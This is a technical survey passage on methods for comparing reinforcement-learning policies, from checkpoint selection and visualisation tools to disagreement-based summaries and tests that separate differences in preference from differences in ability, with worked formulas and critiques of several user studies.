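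The experiment used PPO, a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy, on seven simulated control tasks with 30 seeds each. To measure each policy's quality, Echevarrieta and colleagues ran every policy in a run from the same 500 starting states. Shared starting states make comparisons more precise, because an easy start helps both policies. The common selection rules often returned a policy considerably worse than the best one the run had produced. They recommend validation with a limit on the time it takes. Their accuracy score also accounts for this time by comparing the policy that validation chose with the best policy the run could have reached if it had spent that time on training.

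The main danger in comparing two runs is choosing their checkpoints by different rules. If run A supplies its last checkpoint and run B its best, part of the difference between them comes from the selection. A checkpoint chosen for having the highest of many noisy scores was also probably lucky, so it needs a new score on fresh episodes. Choosing by return also affects which behaviour the analyst sees. In the highway run, the return kept rising as the car crashed more often, so selection by return favours a more dangerous car than selection by survival would.

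The stopping point can distort a comparison in the same way. McFadden and colleagues trained agents to defend a simulated computer network under four sets of hyperparameters, the settings that engineers fix before training, such as the learning rate. After 2.5 million steps, performance had levelled off under two of the sets but was still improving under the other two, so a ranking at that point compares finished agents with unfinished ones.

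### Seeing what many runs did

Once a difference in scores looks reliable, the analyst will want to see what the agents do differently. In *VISITOR*, Metz, Bykovets and colleagues (2023) interviewed specialists about how they do this. The specialists mostly watched videos to examine behaviour, and none regularly used explanation tools. Watching videos works for a few episodes, but a project may record thousands.

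Saldanha, Praggastis and colleagues (2019) built ReLVis, a tool that compresses each episode into a thumbnail, at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. An observation may contain dozens of numbers, which ReLVis reduces to two using principal component analysis, choosing the two combinations of the original numbers that vary most. Plotting these over an episode gives a line, which the developers call a squiggle. Because every run goes through the same reduction, squiggles with similar shapes suggest similar behaviour even across different runs.

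The opening screen groups runs by hyperparameters. For each run, it shows a small reward curve and five squiggles, each representing one episode. The software divides the run into five periods and picks the episode with the median reward from each. The user can arrange the squiggles by reward and episode number, group them by similarity, or play the video of an episode.

In their first case, Saldanha and colleagues trained an agent to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. Using squiggles and videos together, they found three successful strategies: reaching the top in one swing, reaching it in two, and balancing the pendulum when it started upright. The two-swing strategy appeared earlier in training than the others.

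Their second case involved two reward functions, so the amounts of reward were not directly comparable between runs. The task was to drive an underpowered car up a steep hill, which requires backing up the opposite slope to gain momentum. The first function gave reward only for reaching the goal, while the second gave reward for height at every moment. The reward curves still showed that performance was more consistent under the first. Plots of the car's position and actions showed that the first function led to the backing-up strategy, while under the second the car mostly pushed forwards for the immediate gain in height.

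In the last case, a two-legged robot learned to walk and then kept returning to failed gaits. Its behaviour changed quickly from episode to episode, and Saldanha and colleagues suggested that a lower learning rate might help. Testing this hypothesis about the cause would take new runs with several seeds.

Two other tools from this period are similar. Vizarel (2020), a prototype for debugging agents, links views of their states, actions and rewards. RLInspect (2024) adds information about the agent's network.

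He, Lee and colleagues (2020) designed *DynamicsExplorer* to compare what happens inside the network of a robot that tilts a circular maze to roll a ball through a series of gates to the centre. The network includes a memory layer with 256 values that change at every step. He and colleagues tested one trained policy from 12 starting positions at 10 levels of friction, making 120 episodes, and the tool grouped the ball's paths by shape. In the failures that stood out, the ball tended to get stuck at high friction or roll past a gate at low friction. The overshoots came mainly from starts in the top right of the maze, which surprised the engineer who had built the policy.

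The software aligns a failed test with a successful one before comparing them, because the ball may reach the same gate at frame 80 in one and frame 95 in the other. It uses dynamic time warping, which matches moments in the two tests, in order, to minimise the total distance between matched positions. It then subtracts one test's internal values from the other's and colours the result. In one pair of tests that started from similar positions, the policy tilted the maze in a particular direction one more time when the ball overshot than when it went through the gate.

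He and his colleagues used the discovery about the starting position to fix the policy faster. When they trained it further with the ball always starting in the top right, the overshoots disappeared after 300 steps, compared with about 10,000 steps with random starting positions.

They then compared the network's internal activity before and after the repair. It was nearly identical until just before the overshoot, when several components diverged. They searched all the tests for the pattern in those components, and the six closest matches were all overshoots near the same gate. The search shows only that the pattern and overshooting occur together, although they take it as confirmation that the pattern contributed to the failure. To show that the pattern causes overshooting, they would have to change those components' values directly and watch the ball, which they leave to future work.

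### Following one comparison through VISITOR

VISITOR, the tool that Metz and colleagues built, can compare several policies at once. One of their test cases used two agents trained with slightly different settings on Ms. Pac-Man, a maze game in which the player collects dots and avoids ghosts.

The user first loads recorded episodes from both agents. VISITOR then runs UMAP, a method that places similar items close together on a flat map, on all their states together. The agents must share one map to be compared, because the same spot on two separate maps could stand for different situations. Each episode appears as a path from state to state. Paths that run close together show that the agents are meeting similar situations. If the paths separate, either the agents' choices or the game itself has led them into different situations.

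A second panel plots the reward at each step. Experts who tried the tool noticed repeated stretches in which an agent stopped collecting any reward. When a user selects such a stretch, the map highlights the corresponding states. Colouring the states by action showed that both agents were getting stuck, each in its own places and at the same points in different episodes. The user can then open a single step to see the game screen and the probability the agent gave to each action. One expert concluded that the first agent stayed in a corner because there was no immediate reward nearby. All six experts whose answers Metz and colleagues report for this task noticed the lack of progress and identified its cause.

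Despite this success, six of the experts in the first round of the study rated the tool's suitability for comparing agents at only 4.4 out of 7 on average, lower than for the other tasks. They asked to see states side by side and to have synchronised replay. Metz and colleagues made the two agents easier to tell apart and added a "decision point" view. This view merges states that lie within a set distance of each other, bundles the paths between them into thicker lines, and highlights where the bundles split or join. At a split, the user can check whether the two policies give different probabilities to the same actions. This check is essential because two episodes of one policy can also split if a ghost happens to turn the other way.

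After the redesign, two new experts each rated the tool 6 out of 7 for comparison. The improvement is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because there were only two raters and no comparison group using ordinary videos and reward curves.

### Language-model training

Game tools depend on states that can be shown on a map or in a replay. In language-model training, the numbers that drive learning apply to single tokens, the words or word fragments that make up the model's answer. *UNIPO* (Cho, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser tool, released in May 2026, that displays those numbers for five training algorithms. The tool comes with recorded runs in which a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, learns to solve mathematics problems.

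The user first sees the whole run as a circle. Each ring is a metric, such as reward or response length, and each angle is a training step. Selecting a step shows its prompts and the model's responses. The next update will make green tokens more likely and pink tokens less likely. Clicking a token shows the formula that determines its colour, with the actual values filled in.

One example from a run with the algorithm GRPO shows why this is useful. At step 242, a prompt asks for the larger of two numbers whose difference is 3 and whose sum is 31. Every sampled response gives the correct answer, 17, and gets the full reward of 1. Yet every token is white, meaning that the model learns nothing from the prompt. GRPO scores each response against the others in its group:

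$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

With rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct responses score +1 and the wrong ones −1. When the responses are all correct or all wrong, every reward equals the mean and GRPO implementations set the scores to zero, so the updates from those prompts are also zero. Mendi and Bent, who also used GRPO, blame this for their model's failure to improve on conversations where all its sampled decisions were the same mistake. A flat stretch in a reward curve may therefore mean either that the model has mastered its prompts or that it fails them every time.

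UNIPO's comparison mode places two algorithms' formulas side by side and colours the terms that differ. A user can see, for example, that the algorithm DAPO skips groups whose responses are all right or all wrong. The tool doesn't align two runs step by step, which Cho and colleagues consider impractical because each run draws its prompts in a different order. The mode therefore compares training methods and doesn't show whether the resulting models behave differently.

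### Fitting rules to successive checkpoints

With the tools above, the user has to recognise a behaviour in pictures or coloured text. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, July 2026) instead describes each checkpoint by a short list of logical rules and compares the lists.

In one example, a car has to cross an intersection among other vehicles by slowing down, holding its speed or speeding up. The researchers first choose a vocabulary of facts, such as "a vehicle is closer than a given distance", "a vehicle is crossing" and "a vehicle is in the same lane". A program translates every recorded state into these facts and pairs it with the action the car took. A second program, ILASP, searches for the shortest set of rules that reproduces the pairs. Under the rules found at the end of training, the car regulated its speed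 by its distance from crossing vehicles and sped up only when its way was clear.

To compare two rule sets, the researchers apply both to the same situation $c$ and look at the sets of actions they produce, $R_1(c)$ and $R_2(c)$:

$$\delta(c)=1-\frac{|R_1(c)\cap R_2(c)|}{|R_1(c)\cup R_2(c)|}$$

If one set of rules yields "slow down" and the other yields both "slow down" and "hold speed", they share one action out of two, and the distance is 0.5. Veronese and colleagues average this over many situations and call the result the semantic distance. A separate syntactic distance depends on how many rules for an action are identical. The two distances can differ greatly. For example, if one rule says to slow down for a vehicle within 20 metres and the other says within 21 metres, the syntactic distance is 1, the maximum, although the cars would behave almost identically.

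The intersection car's earlier rule sets kept getting closer to the final one after the return had levelled off. In two tasks with several agents, the distances between agents also kept changing after the return had settled. The car is more direct evidence that a policy can keep changing while its return stays flat, because it involves one agent at different times. Its distance curve needs some care, however, because it must end at zero, where the final rule set is compared with itself. Rules fitted to two batches of episodes from the same checkpoint may also differ somewhat, and that difference would be a useful baseline for judging the changes between checkpoints.

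Veronese and colleagues use an activation rate to measure how much of the behaviour the rules capture. For a given action, it is the share of the steps on which the agent performed that action where the rules produce it too. If the car slowed down 200 times and the rules yield "slow down" in 150 of those states, the rate is 75%. In a warehouse task, where two robots fetch shelves, the overall rate rose from about 8% early in training to a peak of almost 30%. Even the best rule sets therefore missed most of what the robots did, and a change in the rules may be only a small part of the change in the policy. The rate also does not fall when a rule produces the action in states where the agent did something else, although ILASP's fitting discourages such rules.

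The breakdown by action is more informative. In the warehouse, the rate for loading a shelf grew considerably during training, while the rates for moving and turning stayed nearly flat. Loading has one purpose and happens in recognisable circumstances, whereas a robot can make the same turn in several ways and for many reasons. In another task, two agents shared the goal of guarding a target from an adversary, but their rules ended up almost as different from each other's as from the adversary's. Veronese and colleagues think the two had probably divided the work by covering different locations.

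### What the user still has to judge

All these methods leave important decisions to the person using them, and their developers tested them in very different ways:

| Method | What the user has to judge | Who tried it |
|---|---|---|
| ReLVis, by Saldanha and colleagues | Which squiggles belong to the same strategy, and what to try next | The developers, in three use cases |
| DynamicsExplorer, by He and colleagues | Which patterns of internal activity to search for | The developers, working with one domain expert |
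| VISITOR, by Metz and colleagues | What a cluster on the map means, and why two paths part | Eight experts, in two rounds |
| UNIPO, by Cho and colleagues | How a difference between formulas will affect a training run | No users; the paper has two hypothetical scenarios |
| Rule fitting, by Veronese and colleagues | Which facts to include in the vocabulary, and whether the rules fit well enough | No users |

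Some of these judgements are made before anything appears on the screen. A larger merging distance in VISITOR makes two policies look more alike, because VISITOR then treats more of their states as the same. A rule learner can't produce a rule about the speed of the vehicle ahead if its vocabulary has no fact for that speed, even if the car relies on it. Episodes that nobody loaded are missing from the comparison.

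Of the five, only the VISITOR study counted how many users reached the right conclusion, and its results show why ratings are a poor substitute. In one task, five experts looked at five episodes from each of five checkpoints of an agent learning Seaquest, a submarine game. Four discovered that the agent had learned to surface for oxygen, but only two noticed that it first had to collect divers for this to work, which was what held back its later progress. The same five gave the tool an average rating of 6 out of 7 for this task.

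In the Ms. Pac-Man task, the experts also had to say which training configuration they preferred and what effect its settings had. They had only one agent from each configuration, so they could see how the two agents differed but could not tell whether a difference came from the settings or the seed.

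## Finding the situations in which two policies act differently

The experts who compared Ms. Pac-Man agents in VISITOR had to study a map of recorded episodes to find where the agents' behaviour diverged. A program can do this search if it can put both policies in the same state and check whether they choose the same action. It will usually find far more differences than anyone could watch, and many of them won't matter, so it also needs a way to select a few.

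### Why separate summaries compare badly

An older approach makes a separate highlight reel for each agent. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, run an agent through simulated episodes and keep short clips around its most important states. They define a state's importance as the gap between the Q-values of the best and worst actions:

$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

Suppose a frog crossing a road has Q-values of 10 for hopping up, 9 for left, 8 for right and −50 for down, into the path of a car. The gap between the best and worst values is 60, so the state ranks high for importance, even though three of the four moves are almost equally good and no competent agent would choose the fourth. A later variant by Huber and colleagues (2020) subtracts the second-best Q-value instead of the worst, which gives 1 here. Under this variant, a state is important only if one action is clearly better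 than all the others. The original formula remains in use, for example in the baseline summaries in the user study of *From Actions to Words* (2025).

Important states often resemble each other, so a highlight reel may contain five similar escapes from a ghost. A version called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one in the reel and replaces that state only if the new one is more important, so less important but different situations can stay in.

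Amir and Amir tested the reels on three Ms. Pac-Man agents, trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes. In the first study, 40 people watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf. They chose the better agent more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips or clips from the start of play. The opening clips were particularly misleading about the best agent, probably because that agent seemed to take more risks early on. In a second study, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV improved choices further for the hardest pair, the agents trained for 200 and 400 episodes.

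Separate reels can therefore help when the agents differ enough in skill. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, explain why such reels work less well for two good agents. Both agents are likely to have their largest Q-value gaps in the same states, such as those just before a collision, and both are likely to act correctly there. Two cars that brake equally well for a stopped vehicle would then have similar reels, even if they overtake very differently. The reels may also happen to show different situations, such as car A on an open road and car B in heavy traffic. The viewer then sees what A did on the open road but not the matching foil, which is what B would have done there.

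Amir and Amir suggested that clips of states where two agents act differently might be more useful for choosing between them. Amitai and Amir later turned this suggestion into an algorithm.

### The DISAGREEMENTS algorithm

In a tiny environment, a program could find the disagreement states, where $\pi_1(s)\neq\pi_2(s)$, by checking every state. In a larger one, DISAGREEMENTS checks only the states that the agents reach in simulation:

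1. The program starts an episode in which one agent, the leader, controls what happens. In every state, it also asks which action the other agent, the disagreer, would take.
2. As long as the two actions match, the leader simply continues.
3. When the actions differ, the program saves the state and lets the disagreer act alone for $h$ steps, recording the states it reaches.
4. The program resets the simulator to the disagreement state. The leader takes its own action there and carries on, with the disagreer again answering at every step, until the next disagreement.
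5. After a set number of episodes, the program pairs each of the disagreer's branches with the leader's states over the same $h$ steps. These pairs are the disagreement trajectories.
6. The agents swap roles and the program repeats the whole procedure.

The swap matters because the leader determines which situations come up. If the leader is a car that always keeps right, it never enters the leftmost lane, so the program can't discover how the two policies differ there.

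Amitai and Amir ran ten episodes for each arrangement and selected five disagreements for the summary. Each clip covered ten states with $h = 5$ in the game Frogger, and twenty states with $h = 10$ on a simulated highway. Both agents appear on screen at once, in boxes of different colours. *Enhancing User Understanding of Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Visual Explanations* (Amitai, 2023) shows a highway example in which the two cars start from the same position and one stays in the top lane while the other moves to the bottom lane.

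### Ranking the disagreements

To choose the five clips, the program estimates how much each disagreement matters. It uses the agents' own Q-values, which may be on very different scales, so it first rescales each agent's values to run from 0 to 1:

$$Q'(s,a)=\frac{Q(s,a)-\min Q}{\max Q-\min Q}$$

The minimum and maximum cover all states and actions. If an agent's Q-values run from −20 to 80, a Q-value of 60 becomes 0.8. The first version of Amitai and Amir's *I Don't Think So* (2021) divided Q-values by the largest absolute Q-value instead. Under that rule, if an agent's Q-values all lay between 90 and 100, every state would score between 0.9 and 1, and the agent's estimates would hardly affect the ranking.

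The value of a state to an agent is its highest rescaled Q-value there. The program adds the two agents' values, $V(s)=V^L(s)+V^D(s)$, where $L$ is the leader and $D$ the disagreer. It then compares the last states of the two branches:

$$\text{Im}=\left|V(s^{L}_{+h})-V(s^{D}_{+h})\right|$$

Suppose the two agents value the leader's last state at 0.8 and 0.7, and the disagreer's at 0.5 and 0.6. The sums are 1.5 and 1.1, so the importance is |1.5 − 1.1| = 0.4.

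The first version also described a score based only on the disagreement state, which measured how much better each agent rated its own action than the other's. That score can be high even when the difference is trivial. For example, one car may overtake on the left and another on the right, each with a low Q-value for the other's choice, but both are in the same place a few seconds later. The last-state score is correctly zero in this case.

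However, the last-state score can also be zero when the difference is fundamental. Suppose the leader values its own last state at 0.9 and the disagreer's at 0.4, while the disagreer values its own at 0.9 and the leader's at 0.4. Both states' values sum to 1.3, so the importance is 0, although the agents prefer opposite outcomes. Adding the two agents' gaps separately, |0.9 − 0.4| + |0.4 − 0.9|, would give 1.0. The published formula favours cases where, by both agents' estimates, one of them ended up worse off, so it is better suited to finding the better player than to finding differences in preference. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) collects disagreements in the same way but tries to separate differences in preference from differences in ability.

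The program fills the summary from the top of the ranking, subject to three rules that prevent repetition. No two clips may begin or end in the same state. The two agents may not share the next-to-last state of a clip. Two clips may share at most three states in Frogger and five on the highway.

### Whether the summaries help people

Amitai and Amir's first study used three Frogger agents that could all play reasonably well. The expert had trained for 2,000 episodes and scored 110,000 on average. An agent that was worse at perceiving oncoming cars scored 55,000 after the same amount of training, and an agent trained for 1,000 episodes scored 50,000. The researchers randomly assigned 74 people to watch either HIGHLIGHTS or DISAGREEMENTS videos and asked them to pick the better agent in each of the three pairs. They paid a ten-cent bonus for each correct answer.

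People who watched the disagreement videos did significantly better on all three pairs. The first version of the paper gives effect sizes (rank-biserial correlations) of 0.49 for each comparison with the expert and 0.24 for the comparison between the two weaker agents. For answers that are either right or wrong, this correlation equals the difference in success rates, so the disagreement videos raised success by about 49 percentage points when the expert was involved and about 24 points when it wasn't. One HIGHLIGHTS clip seems to account for much of the difference. It showed the expert hopping back and forth between logs, which viewers took as a sign of indecision.

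The DISAGREEMENTS group saw both agents together in one video, whereas the HIGHLIGHTS group saw them in separate videos, so the large effect doesn't establish how much the choice of states contributed. A third group watching both agents start from the same randomly chosen states would have separated the benefit of the display from that of the selection.

The second study asked about character instead of skill. Its three highway agents had different rewards, in addition to a reward for avoiding collisions:

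| Agent | What its reward encouraged |
|---|---|
| ClearLane | High speed and a large gap to the vehicle ahead |
| SocialDistance | A large distance from the nearest several vehicles |
| FastRight | High speed and driving in the rightmost lane |

Forty-five people each watched both kinds of summary and judged which agent in a pair showed a given trait more strongly. The results were much weaker. People did significantly better with DISAGREEMENTS only when comparing FastRight with SocialDistance, mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS reel for SocialDistance happened to show the car only in the bottom lane, where FastRight prefers to drive. On one question about ClearLane and FastRight, people did worse with DISAGREEMENTS, though not significantly. Some clips showed ClearLane with no traffic in its lane, so it drove faster than FastRight and looked less careful about distance.

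Amitai and Amir conclude that DISAGREEMENTS is at least as useful as HIGHLIGHTS for this task. This conclusion is too strong, because a study of 45 people could easily miss a moderate disadvantage. Some answers marked wrong may also have described the cars accurately, because the answer key came from the reward functions, and an agent doesn't always learn the behaviour its reward was meant to encourage.

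Neither study found a significant difference in people's confidence or satisfaction. In the Frogger study, one group's videos led them to choose the wrong agent far more often, but they were about as confident in their answers as the other group. In the highway study, most participants rated the two methods as equally beneficial. Among the rest, more found DISAGREEMENTS helpful and free of irrelevant material, while more found HIGHLIGHTS pleasant to watch. The best way to select demonstrations may also depend on why someone is comparing the policies. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), for instance, tests ways of choosing a demonstration that shows the effect of an update.

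### When the policies act at random

DISAGREEMENTS requires each agent to always choose the action with its highest Q-value. Forcing a policy that acts at random to take its most likely action can exaggerate or hide differences between policies. Two cars that overtake with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 would disagree, though they behave almost identically. Two that overtake with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55 would agree, despite the larger difference in their behaviour.

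Yao, Parbhoo and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations*, offer a partial remedy, the diverging state. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the two policies' most probable actions. A diverging state must satisfy

$$a_1\neq a_2\quad\text{or}\quad |\pi_1(a_1\mid s)-\pi_2(a_2\mid s)|>\kappa$$

where $\kappa$ is a threshold that the analyst sets. The policies must also pass the same kind of test for the most probable next state. With a threshold of 0.3, the definition catches the cars with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55, provided that their likely next states differ enough as well. The requirement about next states removes differences without consequences, such as when one car tries to move left from the leftmost lane and the other does nothing. The pair at 0.51 and 0.49 can still count as diverging, because their most probable actions differ. A measure of the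 distance between the full sets of probabilities would treat that pair as nearly identical, but Yao and colleagues prefer the simpler test because real policies are often nearly deterministic.

Yao and colleagues also search more widely than DISAGREEMENTS, which never looks for further differences along the disagreer's branch. They let both policies continue from a diverging state and allow each branch to split again, which finds differences that arise only in new states reached through an earlier difference. They limit the number of splits because the computation required grows exponentially with it.

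### Continuous actions and more than two agents

*Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (Du, Murthy and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) points out another difficulty, which arises when a robot sets its speed and direction as decimal numbers. Two policies for such a robot will almost never choose exactly the same numbers, so nearly every state is a disagreement state. An analyst could ignore differences below a threshold, but would have to tune the threshold by hand for each task, and the choice could greatly affect the summary.

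Du and colleagues instead search for whole scenarios in which the agents' behaviour diverges. Two copies of the simulator run side by side, one for each agent, with the same events in both. At every step, the search receives a reward for the squared difference between the two actions:

$$d_a=\sum_{i}\left(\pi_1(s)_i-\pi_2(s)_i\right)^2$$

Here $i$ runs over the components of the action, such as speed in each direction. Two robots could score highly on this measure by swerving left and right in opposite order while staying close together, so the search also rewards the distance between their final states. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many sequences of events and concentrates on the more promising ones.

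Du and colleagues tested the search on a robot crossing a crowd of ten simulated people. They compared three checkpoints from one training process, with average rewards of 10.0, 16.5 and 21.5. Forty people watched pairs of checkpoints and identified the better one in 95% of cases with scenarios found by the search and 54% with randomly generated ones, where guessing would give 50%. When they ranked all three, 65% of the rankings were correct with the searched scenarios and 30% with the random ones. The search seemed to help most with the two better checkpoints, which about 80% of people found easy to tell apart in the searched scenarios, compared with 35% in the random ones. The study didn't compare this search with DISAGREEMENTS.

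Du and colleagues handle more than two agents by searching each pair separately, which takes $\tfrac12N(N-1)$ searches for $N$ agents, or 3 for three checkpoints and 45 for ten. Searching for the largest contrast also ignores how often the situation occurs, so a viewer may see two robots behave very differently in a crowd that almost never forms. Selecting clips by importance has the same drawback, and Amir and Amir recommend telling viewers how likely the states in a summary are.

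### When there is no simulator to reset

A hospital can't return a patient to an earlier condition to try the other policy's treatment. When earlier states can't be revisited, Yao and colleagues apply their test to every state in the stored data. They then use records of the old policy to estimate what the new one would have achieved, and report a confidence interval because the records may contain few relevant cases.

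*Summarising and Comparing Agent Dynamics with Contrastive Spatiotemporal Abstraction* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2022) describes a method that uses only logged pairs of successive states, each labelled with the policy that produced it. The method requires no Q-values, works for stochastic policies, and can compare any number of policies at once. It starts with a single region that contains every state, then repeatedly splits a region in two, choosing the split that makes the policies easiest to tell apart by their movements between regions. It stops when another split would add too little.

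The measure of how easily the policies can be told apart is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}=H\Big(\sum_i\rho_i J_i\Big)-\sum_i\rho_i H(J_i)$$

$J_i$ is the distribution of policy $i$'s movements between regions, $\rho_i$ is the weight the analyst gives that policy, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Suppose a car behind a slow vehicle can only move into the left lane or continue in the same lane. Car A moves left 80% of the time and car B 20%. Each car's entropy is 0.72 bits. An equal mixture of the two moves left half the time and has an entropy of 1 bit, so the divergence is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. It would be 0 if the cars moved identically and 1 if they never made the same move.

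Bewley and colleagues also use the measure to divide a training run into periods of similar behaviour. In one run, an agent learned to get through a maze over 750 episodes, and the program divided the maze into 12 regions and the run into 10 periods. Two of its first three cuts fell exactly along the maze's two walls, although its only input was the agent's positions. The comparison also revealed a period in which the agent often got stuck below the upper wall. As a check, the researchers gave the program a second run, on a lunar-landing task, in which the agent acted at random for 250 episodes before it began to learn. The program placed all the boundaries between periods in the learning phase.

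The drawback is that the policies never face exactly the same state. If car A usually enters a region at high speed and car B at low speed, they may leave it differently even though they would act alike at the same speed.

*Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) trains a detector to mark the video frames that best distinguish two policies. In one test, both policies earned a high return, and the detector gave its highest scores to states inside an off-limits room.

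### When the values are not comparable

Rescaling puts two agents' Q-values on the same range, but the values still measure different things. The SocialDistance car's Q-values predict future distance from other vehicles, while the FastRight car's predict speed and lane position. An increase of 0.1 in one corresponds to no fixed change in the other, yet the importance formula adds them as if they shared a unit.

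A single extreme value can also distort the scale. Suppose an agent's Q-values mostly lie between 0 and 100, but one disastrous state has a Q-value of −900. After rescaling, the Q-values of all the ordinary states lie between 0.9 and 1. This agent can then contribute at most 0.1 to the importance of an ordinary disagreement, so the other agent's estimates will largely determine the ranking. Amir and Amir also note that an undertrained agent's Q-values may not reflect which states a person would consider important.

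An analyst with a simulator can avoid these problems by ranking disagreements on something measured in the same way for both agents, such as collisions or distance travelled over the next hundred steps. The analyst then has to choose the metric openly instead of relying on the agents' rewards. Ranking this way also works for agents without Q-values, such as those trained with PPO, which normally learns a value estimate for each state but not for each action. That estimate could replace $V$ in the last-state formula, though it would still reflect the agent's own reward.

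### Disagreements between language models

When the policies are language models, an analyst can search for differences without a simulator by giving both models the same unfinished answer and comparing the next token each would write. This is harder once a model has changed files or sent messages, because restoring the text doesn't undo those actions.

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared four pairs of models on mathematics problems. Each pair consisted of a base model and a version of it after reinforcement learning, and every model always chose its most probable token. The two models in a pair chose different tokens at only 1.0 to 4.1% of positions, and these were concentrated where the base model was uncertain how to continue. At nearly all of them, the trained model's choice was among the base model's five most probable tokens, and its average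 rank was about two.

The researchers then let the base model write and substituted the trained model's token at every disagreement. This necessarily reproduced the trained model's accuracy, because replacing every differing token produces the trained model's own answer. In a more informative test, they used the trained model's tokens only at the 1.2 to 8.3% of positions where the base model's uncertainty exceeded a threshold. The result matched the trained model's accuracy for one pair of models, came close for another and clearly improved on the base model for the other two. Random substitutions at the disagreement positions brought no improvement.

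*Sparse but Critical* (2026) extends the comparison to models that sample their tokens. The base and trained models' token probabilities differ at least slightly at almost every position, so the experiment focuses on the positions where they differ most. Inserting a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the base model's answers recovered the trained model's accuracy on competition mathematics. Doing the reverse reduced the trained model's accuracy to the base model's level or below.

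## Stating in words how two policies differ

A search for states where two policies disagree can return thousands of them even on a simple task, and five clips can't show what the rest have in common. To summarize the disagreements in words, a program has to group related ones and describe them in terms the reader knows.

### Preference and ability

Two cars may drive differently because one drives badly, or because both drive well in different styles. Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, call a difference ability-based when one policy is better at the task overall, and preference-based when both are competent but follow different strategies. Anyone choosing between the cars needs to know which kind of difference it is, because everyone should pick a car that drives well over one that drives badly, but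 the choice between a cautious car and a fast one depends on the passenger.

Their program collects disagreements much as Amitai and Amir's does, letting each policy continue alone for ten steps from the state where the two part. Each disagreement then has a starting state $s$ and two outcomes, $o_A$ and $o_B$, which are the states that policies A and B reach. The program counts it as preference-based if it meets three conditions:

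1. Both policies are confident in their choice: $\tfrac12\big[\max\text{softmax}\,Q_A(s)+\max\text{softmax}\,Q_B(s)\big]>0.8$
2. They value the starting state about equally: $|V_A(s)-V_B(s)|<0.1$
3. Each values its own outcome about as much as the other values its own: $|V_A(o_A)-V_B(o_B)|<0.1$

The softmax turns a list of Q-values into positive numbers that add up to 1, by raising $e$ to the power of each Q-value and dividing each result by the total. A number near 1 means that its action has a much higher Q-value than the others. $V$ is again an agent's highest Q-value in a state, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

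Suppose a cautious car values the starting state at 0.70 and a fast car values it at 0.75. Ten steps later, the cautious car is behind another vehicle, in a position it values at 0.85, and the fast car is in front, in a position it values at 0.80. Both gaps are 0.05, so the second and third conditions hold. If the fast car had valued its later position at 0.40, the later gap would be 0.45, and the program would attribute the disagreement to ability. These values are the agents' own estimates, so if an agent overrates a bad position, the program can misclassify a lack of skill as a preference.

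To write its sentence, the program compares the two outcomes of every remaining disagreement, one state feature at a time. A paired t-test checks whether the average difference within the pairs is larger than chance would explain. If the p-value is below 0.05, the program adds the feature to a fixed template, which says that, compared with policy B, policy A prefers states where the feature is larger or smaller.

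### The lane-merging experiment

Gajcin and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that starts in the middle lane and has to merge into the right lane, where another vehicle is driving at constant speed. The car can slow down and merge behind the other vehicle or speed up and merge in front of it. The reward is 1,000 points for merging and −1,000 for crashing, with smaller terms for distance, speed, heading and progress along the road.

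The researchers trained a cautious reference policy with no reward for progress, then trained policies with the weight on progress increasing from 1 to 4. They compared each one with the cautious policy, with a second policy given the same reward and amount of training, and with a policy given only a tenth of the training. The table shows how many of the disagreements in 1,000 drives were preference-based.

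| Weight on progress | Against the cautious policy | Against the twin | Against the undertrained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 1,490 | 0 of 2,910 | 0 of 2,691 |
| 2 | 182 of 2,779 | 0 of 2,000 | 0 of 2,001 |
| 3 | 216 of 2,464 | 0 of 1,843 | 0 of 2,006 |
| 4 | 927 of 2,756 | 0 of 2,000 | 0 of 3,000 |

The filter's results match how the cars drove. With a weight of 1, the car still merged behind the other vehicle, and with higher weights it sped up and merged in front. The total number of disagreements would have been a poor guide, because the twins at weight 1 disagreed with each other more often than any of the four policies disagreed with the cautious one.

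The final sentence is harder to use. According to the template, the cautious policy prefers states with smaller $x$, $y$, heading and speed, and a larger steering angle. Readers who know that $y$ is the distance along the road can work out that this car hangs back. But the sentence omits the size of each difference, and it lists the steering angle as a preference although the angle probably just reflects where the car was in its manoeuvre. With 927 pairs, an average difference of only about 6% of a standard deviation is enough to be significant in the t-test. The test also assumes that the pairs are independent, but three of the twelve totals in the table are exactly 2,000 or 3,000, which suggests that many of the 1,000 drives were nearly identical. The evidence may therefore be much weaker than the number of pairs implies.

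### A threshold that depends on the units of reward

The confidence condition has a more basic problem. The car has five actions. If its Q-values lie between 0 and 1, the clearest possible preference is a value of 1 for one action and 0 for the other four, and the softmax of the best action is then

$$\frac{e^1}{e^1+4e^0}=\frac{2.718}{6.718}\approx 0.40$$

The average of two such numbers can't exceed 0.40 either, so no disagreement could pass a threshold of 0.8. Since the experiment found preference-based disagreements, the softmax must have used Q-values on a wider scale. Gajcin and colleagues mention the scaling only for estimating state values, which fits this reading.

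The condition is easy to meet on unscaled values. The best action reaches a confidence of 0.8 once it leads four equal alternatives by $\ln 16\approx 2.8$ points, in a task where a merge is worth 1,000. An agent with a Q-value of 900 for one action and 895 for each of the other four would get a confidence of 0.97. If the engineers divided all rewards by 1,000, the Q-values would become 0.900 and 0.895 and the best action would stay the same, but the confidence would fall to 0.20, the score for five actions with equal Q-values.

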